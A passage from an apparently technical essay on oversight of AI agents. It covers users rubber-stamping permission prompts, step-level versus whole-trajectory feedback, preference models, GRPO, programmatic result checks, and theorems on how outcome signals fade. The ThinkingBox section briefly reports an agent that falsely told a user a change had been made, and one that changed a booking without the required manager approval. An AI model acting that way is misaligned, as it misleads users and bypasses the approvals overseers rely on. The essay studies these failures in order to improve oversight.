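Many coding agents already ask for something close to step-level feedback, since the user must approve or refuse before they run a command or change a file. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so actual review is probably less careful than these answers suggest.

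Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a point that a reviewer spending a minute on each step would reach in less than an hour.

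Anthropic used the study to support an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands, so the company had an interest in the comparison. The testers worked in a test environment, where they would not have lost their own files by making a mistake. Both are reasons to doubt that 13.6% is typical, but they don't explain why testers became less likely to refuse as the session went on.

People did much better in Yan's experiment, where participants without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the seven. But they had only 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. Testers in the Claude Code study saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to what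 a reviewer of every step would face.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half. Approval of human programmers' changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. However, the agents may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of code quality to rule this out.

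Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. Without it, users often faced hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine whatever the script contains.

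Records of these approvals could give developers step labels at no extra cost, but if reviewers miss dangerous commands as often as the testers did, about 86% of those commands would be labeled "good" in the training data. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

### Where live human feedback works

People can give useful live feedback if they judge few enough steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to compare with what the user wanted. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

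Experienced users seem to move towards this kind of supervision. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching for trouble instead of approving each action, although the interruption rate doesn't show how many errors they miss. Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But it may fail to ask when it is wrong and shows no sign of doubt.

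Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible. If 100 agents each take a step every 10 seconds and wait for a person only before irreversible actions, they produce at most 288 review requests an hour. If each review takes a minute, this requires about five reviewers, plus a few more for busy moments. Each agent would pause for a minute after about 21 minutes of work, which slows it down by around 5%.

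A Claude model produced the 0.8% estimate. Nearly half of the actions in the data came from software engineering, so the share could be much higher in other kinds of work. A minute may also be too short for these reviews. For example, whoever approves the Lisbon flights has to notice that the hotel reserved one step earlier already put the trip over budget.

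## Training from one judgement per trajectory

If people review only an agent's irreversible actions, they never see most of its steps. A developer can still use judgements of whole trajectories to train a model to score those steps, because similar steps appear in many trajectories, and a kind of step that keeps appearing in bad ones is more likely to be a bad step.

### Splitting a score among the steps

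Return decomposition turns this idea into arithmetic. The return is the total reward of a trajectory, and the method looks for step scores that add up to it. If a person gave trajectory i the score Rᵢ, and its steps are sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂ and so on, training looks for the scoring function r that makes this total as small as possible:

Σᵢ (Rᵢ − Σₜ r(sᵢₜ))²

The inner sum is the predicted score of one trajectory. The formula squares the difference between each trajectory's predicted score and its judgement, then adds up the squares. This is least squares, the same method used to fit a line through points.

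Suppose a person rates three short attempts at travel bookings from 0 to 10.

| Attempt | Steps | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for flights (F), checks the hotel's nightly price (C) | 8 |
| 2 | Searches for flights (F), guesses the hotel's price (G) | 2 |
| 3 | Guesses the hotel's price (G), then checks it (C) | 4 |

The ratings give three equations: F + C = 8, F + G = 2 and C + G = 4. Adding them and halving the result gives F + C + G = 7, and subtracting each equation from this total gives F = 3, C = 5 and G = −1. The negative value of G shows that guessing did harm, even though the person never rated individual steps.

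Real ratings conflict. If another attempt with the same steps as attempt 1 gets a 6, no step scores can match both ratings. Least squares then fits their average of 7, which gives F = 2.5, C = 4.5 and G = −0.5.

Whether the method works depends on which steps the trajectories share. Suppose that in attempt 3 the agent instead searches for flights and reads the hotel's reviews (R), for a rating of 5. There are now three equations and four unknowns, so any value of F can fit the ratings perfectly. For example, F = 3 gives C = 5, G = −1 and R = 2, while F = 0 gives C = 8, G = 2 and R = 5.

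Checking the price scores 6 points more than guessing it in all of these solutions, because F appears in all three attempts and cancels out. That difference is enough for a policy that must do one or the other. But a monitor that halts the agent at a negative score depends on the individual scores, and guessing is negative in the first solution and positive in the second. If guessing scores +2, a policy that can add steps freely might also learn to guess repeatedly.

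To test whether the ratings determine every score, one can make a table with a row for each trajectory and a column for each kind of step, where each entry is the number of times that step occurs in that trajectory. The scores are unique only if no column is a weighted sum of the others. Two steps that always occur together fail this test, because the ratings determine only the sum of their scores. Many standard solvers then return the smallest scores that fit, which splits the sum equally between the two steps.

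An agent rarely takes exactly the same step twice, so in practice the steps are scored by a neural network, which gives similar scores to similar steps. Training on a price check on one hotel's page then helps the network score one on another's. However, the step scores depend partly on which steps the network treats as similar, and a good fit to the trajectories' ratings doesn't prove that the network has divided those ratings correctly among the steps.

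### Comparing two trajectories

Ratings also require people to use the scale in the same way every time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They used the standard formula for comparisons, known as the Bradley-Terry model, but with sums of step scores in place of single scores:

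P(u preferred to v) = exp(Σ r(u)) / (exp(Σ r(u)) + exp(Σ r(v))) = σ(Σ r(u) − Σ r(v))

Here Σ r(u) is the sum of the step scores in u, and σ is again the sigmoid function. Steps that occur in both trajectories cancel out, so comparing attempts 1 and 2 in the table gives information about checking and guessing but not about the flight search.

Training on one comparison raises the score of every step in the preferred trajectory by the same amount and lowers the score of every step in the other. The change is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. This factor is 0.12 if the model gave that choice 88%, and 0.88 if it gave 12%. The score of a sound step in the rejected trajectory falls along with that of the mistake, and recovers only if the step appears in the preferred trajectory in other comparisons.

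Christiano and colleagues showed participants pairs of one- to two-second video clips from simulated robots and Atari games. Participants could choose one clip, call the two equal or say that they couldn't compare them. A comparison took three to five seconds on average. Meanwhile, the policy trained on the reward model's current scores and supplied new clips. The system trained several reward models and picked the pairs on which their predictions differed most, although choosing pairs this way made the results worse on some tasks. The formula also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answered at random.

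| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, failure to pass the first level of Qbert |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned the behaviour |
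| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed almost level for much of each episode |

The people judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. Each robotics task and Atari game took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and the three new behaviours took about an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. In Enduro, an agent trained on people's comparisons did better than one trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. However, each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, and learned rewards generally made training less stable.

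The comparisons had to continue during training. When the reward model learned only from clips collected at the start, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies.

Christiano and colleagues also tested a form of return decomposition, in which a program supplied the true total reward of each clip and the model fitted its step scores to those totals by least squares. Comparisons worked much better than totals on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely. On the Atari games, where the totals had been reduced to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

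### Why a clip is a middle case

A clip covers many steps but only a small part of a trajectory. Judging it once costs less than judging each of its steps, and a negative judgement narrows the search for the mistake to that clip. Lengthening the clips reduces the number of judgements needed to cover a trajectory but makes mistakes harder to locate. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame.

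Very short clips wasted people's time, because viewers needed a while to understand the situation. Above a certain length, the time people spent on a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length, and Christiano and colleagues used the shortest clips for which this was true. On the robotics tasks, using single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons to get the same result. Earlier work by Akrour and colleagues had used whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that work, in less than ten times as much human time.

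These savings depend on a person being able to judge the behaviour at a glance. At a minute per step, comparing two ten-step clips of an agent's work would take 20 minutes. Making 5,500 such comparisons would take about 1,800 hours and cost about $37,000 at $20 an hour.

A clip can also leave out what makes a step wrong. In steps 5 to 7 of the Lisbon booking, the agent adds up two prices, finds the total well under the limit and books. A person who saw only those steps would probably approve of them, because the agent misread the price in step 4. There may have been a similar problem with Qbert, where short clips could be confusing and hard to judge. For office work or programming, a useful clip would probably need a summary of what came before it.

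### Tasks that one bad step ruins

Adding up step scores suits a robot that earns a little reward for every metre it runs, but it is the wrong rule for a proof. If good steps score 1 and bad ones −1, a ten-step proof with one fatal mistake gets 8, while a correct five-step proof gets 5. Taking the average fixes this ranking, but training on a wrong answer still pushes down the score of every line, including the correct ones.

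Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the rule that a solution is only as good as its worst step. For each step t, their process reward model predicts pₜ, the probability that the solution contains a mistake anywhere up to that point. It then combines these predictions into one probability that the whole solution is wrong:

P = Σₜ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

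The weights wₜ add up to 1, and the most suspicious steps get the largest weights. Training compares P with the only label available, which is whether the final answer was right. The number α, called the temperature, controls how unequal the weights are. Suppose the model predicts 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 for a four-step solution whose last line is wrong:

| Rule | Weight of the last step | P |
|---|---|---|
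| Plain average | 25% | 0.30 |
| α = 1 | 43% | 0.44 |
| α = 0.2 | 95% | 0.86 |
| Maximum only | 100% | 0.90 |

Using the maximum alone failed when Jia and colleagues tried it, although it would follow the rule most closely. The last prediction covers the entire solution, so the model could fit every label with that prediction alone. The model gave a meaningless constant for all the earlier steps and in effect became an outcome reward model. The softer weights prevent this by giving every step some influence on P.

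In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues set α to 1, which makes P closer to an average than to a maximum. Even perfect predictions of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would give a P of only 0.48. Training would penalise the model for this and could push it to raise its predictions for the three sound steps. Jia and colleagues recognise this danger, and their proof that the method recovers the correct step labels holds only when α is small enough.

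The method nevertheless performed well with a temperature of 1. Jia and colleagues trained on mathematical solutions labelled only by their final answers and tested the models on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first mistake in a solution, if there is one. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 37.6, compared with 30.9 for the best competing method that used no human step labels. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 40.2 and 38.1, but the competitor did better on the two harder of the four problem sets. The method also picked a right answer 55.2% of the time in best-of-N selection on 500 competition problems, averaged over three solvers and three values of N. The next best method reached 54.2%, and choosing the most common answer reached 50.2%.

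In another experiment, Jia and colleagues came closer to measuring what step labels add. They reduced PRM800K's human step labels to one label per solution, then trained one model on the reduced labels and another on the full set. With α at 0.2, the model trained on the reduced labels was nearly as good at finding mistakes as the one trained on the full set. They still say that their approach performs worse overall than models trained on human step labels.

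The human time saved depends on where the single label comes from. With an answer key, labelling takes almost no human time. Without one, little time is saved, because a person has to find a mistake anyway. Choosing α also requires some step labels, since final answers aren't enough to determine which value is best for finding mistakes. Jia and colleagues chose α using one of ProcessBench's four problem sets, and the best value was 1 for one model and 0.2 for another.

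All these tests used mathematics. An agent can repair its own mistakes, so a trajectory that contains a mistake can still deserve a good verdict. Jia and colleagues outline an adaptation for solutions that backtrack. For an agent, the model would have to predict whether a mistake will go unrepaired, which may depend on steps not yet in its input.

### Step scores from the results of agents' tasks

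In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of reward model on agents that shopped online, did simulated household chores, played text games and used software tools. A program in each task's environment scored the final result, usually as the share of the task completed. The agent, an 8-billion-parameter language model, attempted each task five times, and a reward model chose one attempt.

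One of these reward models was a form of return decomposition. It used two copies of a language model, one fixed and one in training, and scored a step by how much more likely the trained copy was to take it:

rₜ = β log(π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ))

Here aₜ is the action, sₜ is the situation, π and π₀ are the probabilities from the trained copy and the fixed copy, and β sets the scale. Probabilities multiply along a trajectory and logarithms turn products into sums, so the step scores add up to a score for the whole trajectory. Xia and colleagues used least squares to fit that total to the result of each of 16 attempts per training task.

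| How the agent's answer was chosen | Average score on nine tasks |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no reward model | 52.7 |
| Best of five, a language model as judge | 52.1 |
| Best of five, step scores learned from results alone | 54.7 |
| Best of five, step scores from a tree search | 61.5 |

Learning from results alone raised the average by 2.0 points, while the tree search, which estimates a step's value by letting the agent continue from it many times, raised it by 8.8. Learning from results alone improved the score in a maze game from 52 to 68 but lowered it from 48.5 to 35.4 in simulated science experiments. When Xia and colleagues used an agent already trained on household chores, both methods raised its score on those chores from 71.6 to 94.8. Neither method needed human labels, but the tree search took more computing time.

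Xia and colleagues also compared training a reward model with training the agent itself. Training the agent on one of three tasks lowered its scores on the other two by between 8 and 44 points. Using a reward model trained on one task mostly raised scores on the others, and at worst lowered them by about 2 points. A developer with few judgements may therefore benefit more from using them to train a reward model than to train the agent.

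### Giving every step the same credit

Developers can also train the policy on final judgements without scoring steps at all. GRPO compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task and gives attempt i the value

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every step in the attempt receives this value as its credit. Suppose an agent attempts the Lisbon booking eight times. Two attempts stay within the budget and score 1, and the other six score 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every step in a successful attempt gets +1.73 and every step in a failed one gets −0.58.

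Much of the undeserved penalty on sound steps in failed attempts cancels out across the group. If all eight attempts began with the same flight search, its total credit is 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. If five of the failed attempts misread the price and no successful one did, the misreading's total credit is −2.9. Real groups are rarely this regular, and a harmless step that happens to occur mainly in failed attempts loses credit. Long trajectories give this more chances to happen.

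The method learns nothing from a task when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because all the rewards then equal the mean. A developer therefore needs tasks that the policy completes only some of the time.

### Letting a program judge the result

Microsoft's ThinkingBox combines uniform credit with final judgements that no person has to make. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe it as a test environment in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer or employee and changes records in a company's database. The benchmark built on it has 507 tasks from retail, travel, insurance and internal support at a bank and a consultancy. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. Each check gives 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product:

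V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

One failed check therefore fails the whole attempt. The agent can reach the required state by any route, but it fails if any change is missing, wrong or extra. In an example from Microsoft, an agent told a traveller it had added a quiet-room request to a booking, but the special-requests field was still empty. A person who read only the conversation would probably have passed the attempt.

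Li and colleagues used the verdict as the reward for training Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with GRPO. Before training, they ran the model on a pool of tasks separate from the benchmark and kept 187 with an estimated success rate between 8% and 90%. Training ran for 50 rounds, each with eight attempts at each of 18 tasks, or 7,200 attempts in total. On the benchmark, with 20 attempts at every task, the success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. The gain was largest in the bank's internal support, from 47.9% to 62.4%, and smallest in retail, from 64.0% to 67.9%.

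The trained model also became more consistent. Kundu and Milletari report in *ThinkingBox* (2026) that the number of tasks it completed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. In one benchmark task, a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking, and the change needs a manager's approval. The model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts before training and in none afterwards.

The number of tasks the model completed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026). The researchers say this happened because training made the model repeat approaches that already worked sometimes, at the expense of rarer ones. That fits GRPO, which can reinforce only what the policy already manages to do. It is less clear how far the gain carries over to new kinds of work. PyTorchKR points out that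 Microsoft's post describes the benchmark as different in kind from the training tasks, while the notes published with the code describe it as new tasks from the same kinds of workflow.

The checks saved a lot of human judgement. The benchmark's tasks need about six actions each. If the training tasks were similar, judging every action in 7,200 attempts would have taken about 720 hours, at a minute per action. Instead, people had to write and test the checks. The program judged about 38 attempts at each of the 187 tasks, so a check saved time if it took a person less than about four hours to prepare. It can also be reused in later training runs without further human work.

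Such checks replace human judgement only where someone can define success in advance as a program. Li and colleagues removed tasks with ambiguous goals or several defensible outcomes, and people inspected every remaining case by hand. Thirty tasks also had requirements that the database couldn't show, such as keeping confidential information out of the reply, and a language model judged those requirements. For the other 477, the program ignored what the agent told the user. A program could check that the Lisbon trip costs no more than €700, but if the user had asked for a nice hotel that isn't too expensive, somebody would still have to decide whether the booking met the request.

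## How much a final judgement reveals about early steps

ThinkingBox's tasks take about six actions each, so few steps come between an early mistake and the final judgement. Trajectories in LongRCA Bench average 156 steps, so an average of 155 steps follow the first, and any of them can change the result. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, supervision from results alone becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer.

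Two theorems about how many trajectories must be judged to learn about early steps from final results seem to conflict. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the number needs to grow only as a power of the trajectories' length, as long as the data cover the right situations. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proved that the number needed to judge an early step from results alone can grow exponentially.

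### When correct totals are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie study the least-squares method of splitting each trajectory's score among its steps. An old policy produces the trajectories, and a new policy later trains on the fitted step scores. Concentrability, which has two versions, measures how well the trajectories cover what the new policy does.

State-action concentrability compares the policies one step at a time. For every situation s and action a at a given point in the task, it divides the new policy's probability of reaching s and taking a by the old policy's probability of doing so. The largest of these ratios is C:

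C = max p_new(s, a) / p_old(s, a)

Trajectory concentrability does the same for a whole trajectory τ:

D = max p_new(τ) / p_old(τ)

Suppose an agent has two equally good search tools. The old policy picks one at random at every step, and the new policy always uses the first. At any single step, the new policy uses the first tool twice as often as the old policy, so C is 2. But in an eight-step task, the old policy uses the first tool at every step in one of 256 attempts on average, so D is 256. For a 156-step task, C is still 2 and D is about 9 × 10⁴⁶.

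Before this work, the usual analysis of learning from totals depended on D, which makes long tasks look hopeless. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie replaced it with C. Their Theorem 1 covers totals between 0 and 1 and limits the error in the new policy's predicted average score:

error ≤ c × T^(3/2) × √(C × ln(m/δ) / n)

Here T is the number of steps, n is the number of judged trajectories, and m is the number of scoring functions the method can choose from. The bound fails with probability at most δ, and c is an unspecified constant.

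To keep the bound fixed, n has to grow as T³. A task with ten times as many steps needs up to a thousand times as many judgements, and going from the 8 steps of the Lisbon booking to 156 requires up to 7,400 times as many. These figures come from an upper bound, so the number actually needed may be much smaller. The estimate also assumes that C stays low as tasks get longer.

That assumption is strong for agents. If the "situation" includes everything that has happened so far, the last situation identifies the whole trajectory, and C becomes as large as D. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie point this out for language models that treat all the text so far as the state. Agents built on these models usually read their own record as they work. The theorem helps only if a shorter description, such as the bookings made and the money left, determines the scores and what can happen next.

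### Why errors in the step scores can cancel out

A reward model can get a total right by overrating one step and underrating another, and a new policy might then take only the overrated step. The proof shows that good coverage mostly prevents this, which is why correct totals are enough.

Suppose an agent can reach a list of hotels through a search engine (A) or a booking site (B), and can then choose the cheapest hotel (X) or the best-rated one (Y). A reward model overrates A by 0.3, underrates X by 0.3 and gets the other two right.

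| Trajectory | Error in the total |
|---|---|
| A, then X | 0 |
| A, then Y | +0.3 |
| B, then X | −0.3 |
| B, then Y | 0 |

If the old policy produced all four combinations, the fit would correct the two wrong totals. The only errors that could remain would overrate A and B by the same amount and underrate X and Y by that amount. The individual scores would then be wrong, but every total would be right, including those for combinations that the new policy uses much more often.

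This argument works for any situation that the old policy visits often, because different beginnings lead into it and different endings follow. Errors can still go undetected in rarely visited situations, but C limits how much more often the new policy reaches them. If C is 5, a situation that occurred in one in a thousand old attempts occurs in at most five in a thousand new ones. Adding up these risks over the trajectory introduces a factor that is a power of T rather than exponential in T.

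Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude from this that if step-level feedback trains better policies in practice, the cause is probably a weakness in the training methods rather than a lack of information in the totals.

### What the missing step judgements cost

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out more exactly how many trajectories are needed. They let each step score between 0 and 1, so totals run up to T, and they allow noisy judgements that are right on average. The number of trajectories needed for a given error then grows as T⁴, and they proved that no method can do better in the worst case. If the error is instead measured as a share of the highest possible total, the number grows as T², so ten times the steps require a hundred times the trajectories. This is slower than the T³ growth in the earlier theorem,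 but that theorem also covers tasks in which a single step carries the entire score.

Ren and Xie put the growth in the number of trajectories needed at T³ with a judgement on every step and T⁴ with one judgement per trajectory, where T is the number of steps in a trajectory. Step-level feedback needs T judgements on each trajectory, so in the worst case the total number of judgements grows at about the same rate for both. A whole trajectory also takes longer to judge than a single step, so trajectory-level feedback might then save no human time. Ordinary tasks may be far from the worst case, and a program that checks results removes the problem because each judgement then takes almost no human time.

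Similar results hold for comparisons between trajectories, but the error bound has an additional factor. In Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's version for preferences, this factor is e^(2V), where V is the range of the total scores. Each extra point of range multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same error guarantee by more than 50. When one attempt is far better than another, people nearly always choose it, so their choices provide little information about the size of the gap.

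### How the effect of an early step fades

Emadi's work covers factories as well as AI models, since a factory that tests only finished products also has to find out which stage caused a defect. The analysis reduces each situation to what matters for the result, such as whether an AI agent booking travel is on track to stay within the budget.

Suppose a good first step leaves the agent on track 72% of the time and a bad one 50%. Each later step has a 2.6% chance of knocking an on-track agent off track, and the same chance of bringing an off-track agent back. The 22-percentage-point gap then shrinks by about 5% per step. After 72 steps it is half a point, and after 155 steps it is about 0.006 points. Someone who sees only whether attempts succeeded needs about 10,000 results to detect the half-point gap and about 62 million to detect the 0.006-point gap.

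Emadi measures the gap with a quantity called the χ²-divergence. If p is the probability of each situation after a good step and q is its probability after a bad one, the signal strength is

S = Σ (p − q)² / q

In the example, S is 0.22²/0.5 + 0.22²/0.5, or about 0.2. The contraction rate η is the largest share of the signal that can remain after one more step. For an agent that switches between on track and off track with probability x, η is (1 − 2x)², which is 0.9 here. After d more steps, the signal is at most S × ηᵈ.

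Distinguishing a good step from a bad one takes roughly enough results to make n × S × ηᵈ equal to 1. Solving for d gives the greatest distance from the end at which n results can still reveal anything about a step, which Emadi calls the critical horizon:

critical horizon = ln(n × S) / ln(1/η)

Emadi's example is a chip factory with 10,000 test wafers and a signal strength of 0.2. Since ln(10,000 × 0.2) is 7.60, the horizon is 47 stages (7.60/0.163) at a rate of 0.85 and 72 stages (7.60/0.105) at a rate of 0.90. A factory with 50 stages would therefore need an intermediate check at 0.85 but not at 0.90.

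The table applies the same formula to an agent, with S fixed at 0.2. The rates are assumptions. Emadi did not measure them for agents, and the values 0.85 and 0.90 come from the factory example.

| Contraction rate η | Chance per step of going off track or recovering | Reach of 10,000 results | Results needed to judge the first of 156 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3.9% | 47 steps | 440 billion |
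| 0.90 | 2.6% | 72 steps | 62 million |
| 0.95 | 1.3% | 148 steps | 14,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.25% | 756 steps | 24 |

At a rate of 0.90, doubling the number of results extends the reach by only 6.6 steps. Even at one minute each, judging 62 million results would take about a million hours and cost $21 million at $20 an hour, only to settle whether one kind of first step is better than another. But the number of results needed depends heavily on the rate, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 cuts that number by a factor of more than 4,000.

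### How much a faded step matters

The mathematics also limits how much a step whose signal has faded can affect the result. At a rate of 0.90, the choice of first step in a 156-step task changes the agent's success rate by at most six in 100,000. But if a mistake such as misreading the hotel's price cuts the chance of success from nine in ten to zero, a handful of results will reveal the difference, however many steps follow.

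A mistake made far from the end can therefore still affect the final judgement. The original errors in LongRCA Bench often occur dozens of steps before the end, but they still spoiled the result, so their effect on the final judgement may have weakened very little.

An early step's signal in the final result can fade because later steps repair the damage or other influences outweigh it. A developer who only wants a higher success rate then loses little by misjudging the step. The signal can also fade because nearly every attempt fails, whether the early step was right or wrong. If each step has a 10% chance of a fatal mistake, only one attempt in 12 million gets through the 155 steps after a perfect first step. The first step matters a great deal, but only to a policy that has become much more reliable. If the chance of a fatal mistake were 1% per step, 21% of attempts would get through,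 and a developer could soon tell from the results which first steps were fatal.

### Why both theorems can hold

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie give an upper limit on the judgements needed that grows as T³, and Emadi gives a lower limit that grows exponentially. According to Emadi, the two are compatible because the upper limit also depends on concentrability, C, which itself grows exponentially in long tasks where any step may fail. In the task with a 10% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, the old policy completes 156 steps without one in about one attempt in 14 million. A perfect policy does so every time, so C is about 14 million, and the bound in Theorem 1 is still true but too loose to be useful.

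Ren and Xie found a case that coverage alone doesn't explain. A combination lock with T switches illustrates it. Each switch has a right and a wrong position, and the lock opens only if every switch is right. The old policy sets the switches at random, so each correct setting appears in half of the attempts and C is only 2. Yet with 20 switches, about one attempt in a million opens the lock, and all the others produce the same result, "failed". Ren and Xie proved that in such tasks, learning from results alone can take a number of attempts that grows as 2ᵀ.

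Theorem 1 doesn't apply to this lock because the result is a product of step scores, not a sum. A developer could turn it into a sum by giving a point only at the last switch and treating the earlier settings as part of the situation. But the old policy would almost never reach the situation where all the earlier switches are right, so C would rise to 2ᵀ. The problem would be no easier, because the difficulty would come from coverage instead of the scoring rule.

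In the travel example, an agent can go off track and recover. The agent is often on track and often off it, so coverage can be good, and the result can count as a score for the last step alone. Even so, the signal about the first step fades exponentially. The two theorems are compatible because they answer different questions. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theorem is about predicting a policy's total score, while Emadi's is about telling from results whether one step was good.

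Emadi's minimum also applies only to tests that use the final results alone. A learner that can recognise situations in the record can work backwards, learning from results which late situations tend to lead to success, and then which earlier steps lead to those situations. In the travel example, it could measure directly that good first steps leave more agents on track. This requires being able to tell from the record whether an agent is on track, which is often the information a human judgement would have supplied.

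Even a short task can be hard to learn from a final score alone. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) constructed a two-step task whose reward depends on d unknown numbers. Known methods need a number of attempts that grows as d² when each step is scored, but the number grows exponentially in d when only the total is available. For agents that gather their own data, they also proved a positive result like Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's. An agent that first fits a reward model and then uses its scores to explore can get stuck where it collects nothing informative, so their method fits the reward model and the plan together.

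### Why many parallel attempts may add little

Methods such as GRPO make several attempts from the same starting point. More attempts reduce the noise in an average, but less so if their results tend to agree. If any two results have correlation ρ, Emadi calculates that W attempts are worth as much as

W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, 10 attempts count as 3.6 and 100 count as 4.8. The number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 in this case. At a contraction rate of 0.90, a developer with 10,000 starting points could extend the critical horizon from 72 steps to 87 by making unlimited attempts from each. Judging the first of 156 steps would still take about 12 million separate starting points.

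Results agree when all the attempts inherit the same early mistake or when the model repeats the same habit in each one. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a language model's choices are, makes the attempts more varied and lowers the correlation between their results. But it also adds randomness to every later step, which can make the signal fade faster. Emadi therefore expects an intermediate temperature to work best.

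The limit applies when a developer wants to draw conclusions about a kind of step across many tasks. A hundred attempts at one easy booking, for example, show little about other bookings. GRPO partly avoids this problem because it compares attempts at the same task, which removes the effect of the task's difficulty. The limit does not apply to measuring how often the policy succeeds from one particular situation, because the developer can run the policy from there many times with independent random choices, and every attempt adds full information.

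### What Emadi's experiments tested

Emadi used only simulations to test how signals fade. In artificial processes with ten possible situations and a preset contraction rate, the measured signal followed the formula exactly. This confirms the algebra, but the match was guaranteed because the processes were built to meet the theorem's assumptions. In another simulation, with a rate of 0.7 and 1,000 results for each of two alternatives, a simple test identified the right one 89% of the time at a distance of one step. Its accuracy fell to chance at about 23 steps, slightly short of the predicted limit of 26.

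The experiments with a real language model covered other parts of the theory, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With up to 16 attempts per problem, the results of attempts at the same problem had an average correlation of about 0.49, and 16 attempts were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation probably comes from differences in difficulty, since a model gets most attempts right on an easy problem and most wrong on a hard one. The correlation may be quite different for agents.

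Emadi also examined 50 solutions, each 23 to 48 steps long. In eight of them, an automatic check rated at least 80% of the steps correct even though the final answer was wrong. In six of the eight, the check passed every step, because it tested only for inconsistent calculations and could miss a mistake in setting up the problem. These cases show a weakness in the check as much as in adding up scores.

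None of these experiments measured how fast a signal fades in a language model's reasoning or an agent's work. Emadi cites a 2024 study by Kazemnejad and colleagues, in which models trained on results to predict success gave nearly the same prediction for every early step. Fading signals would produce this, but so could poor training. Emadi suggests estimating the rate by letting a model continue from different beginnings and measuring how much the situations it reaches next overlap, since more overlap means faster fading.

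### What slows the fading in agents' work

Agent tasks often provide evidence before they end. Emadi counts running code, using tools and checking proofs as intermediate inspections, because each can reveal the effect of recent steps before later ones obscure it. Suppose a coding agent writes a function at step 30 of 156 and tests it at step 40. With a signal strength of 0.2 and a contraction rate of 0.90, judging step 30 takes about 14 test results, compared with 2.9 million final results. However, the inspection has to examine the right thing. A hotel's confirmation message, for example, shows that the reservation exists but not that it fits the budget.

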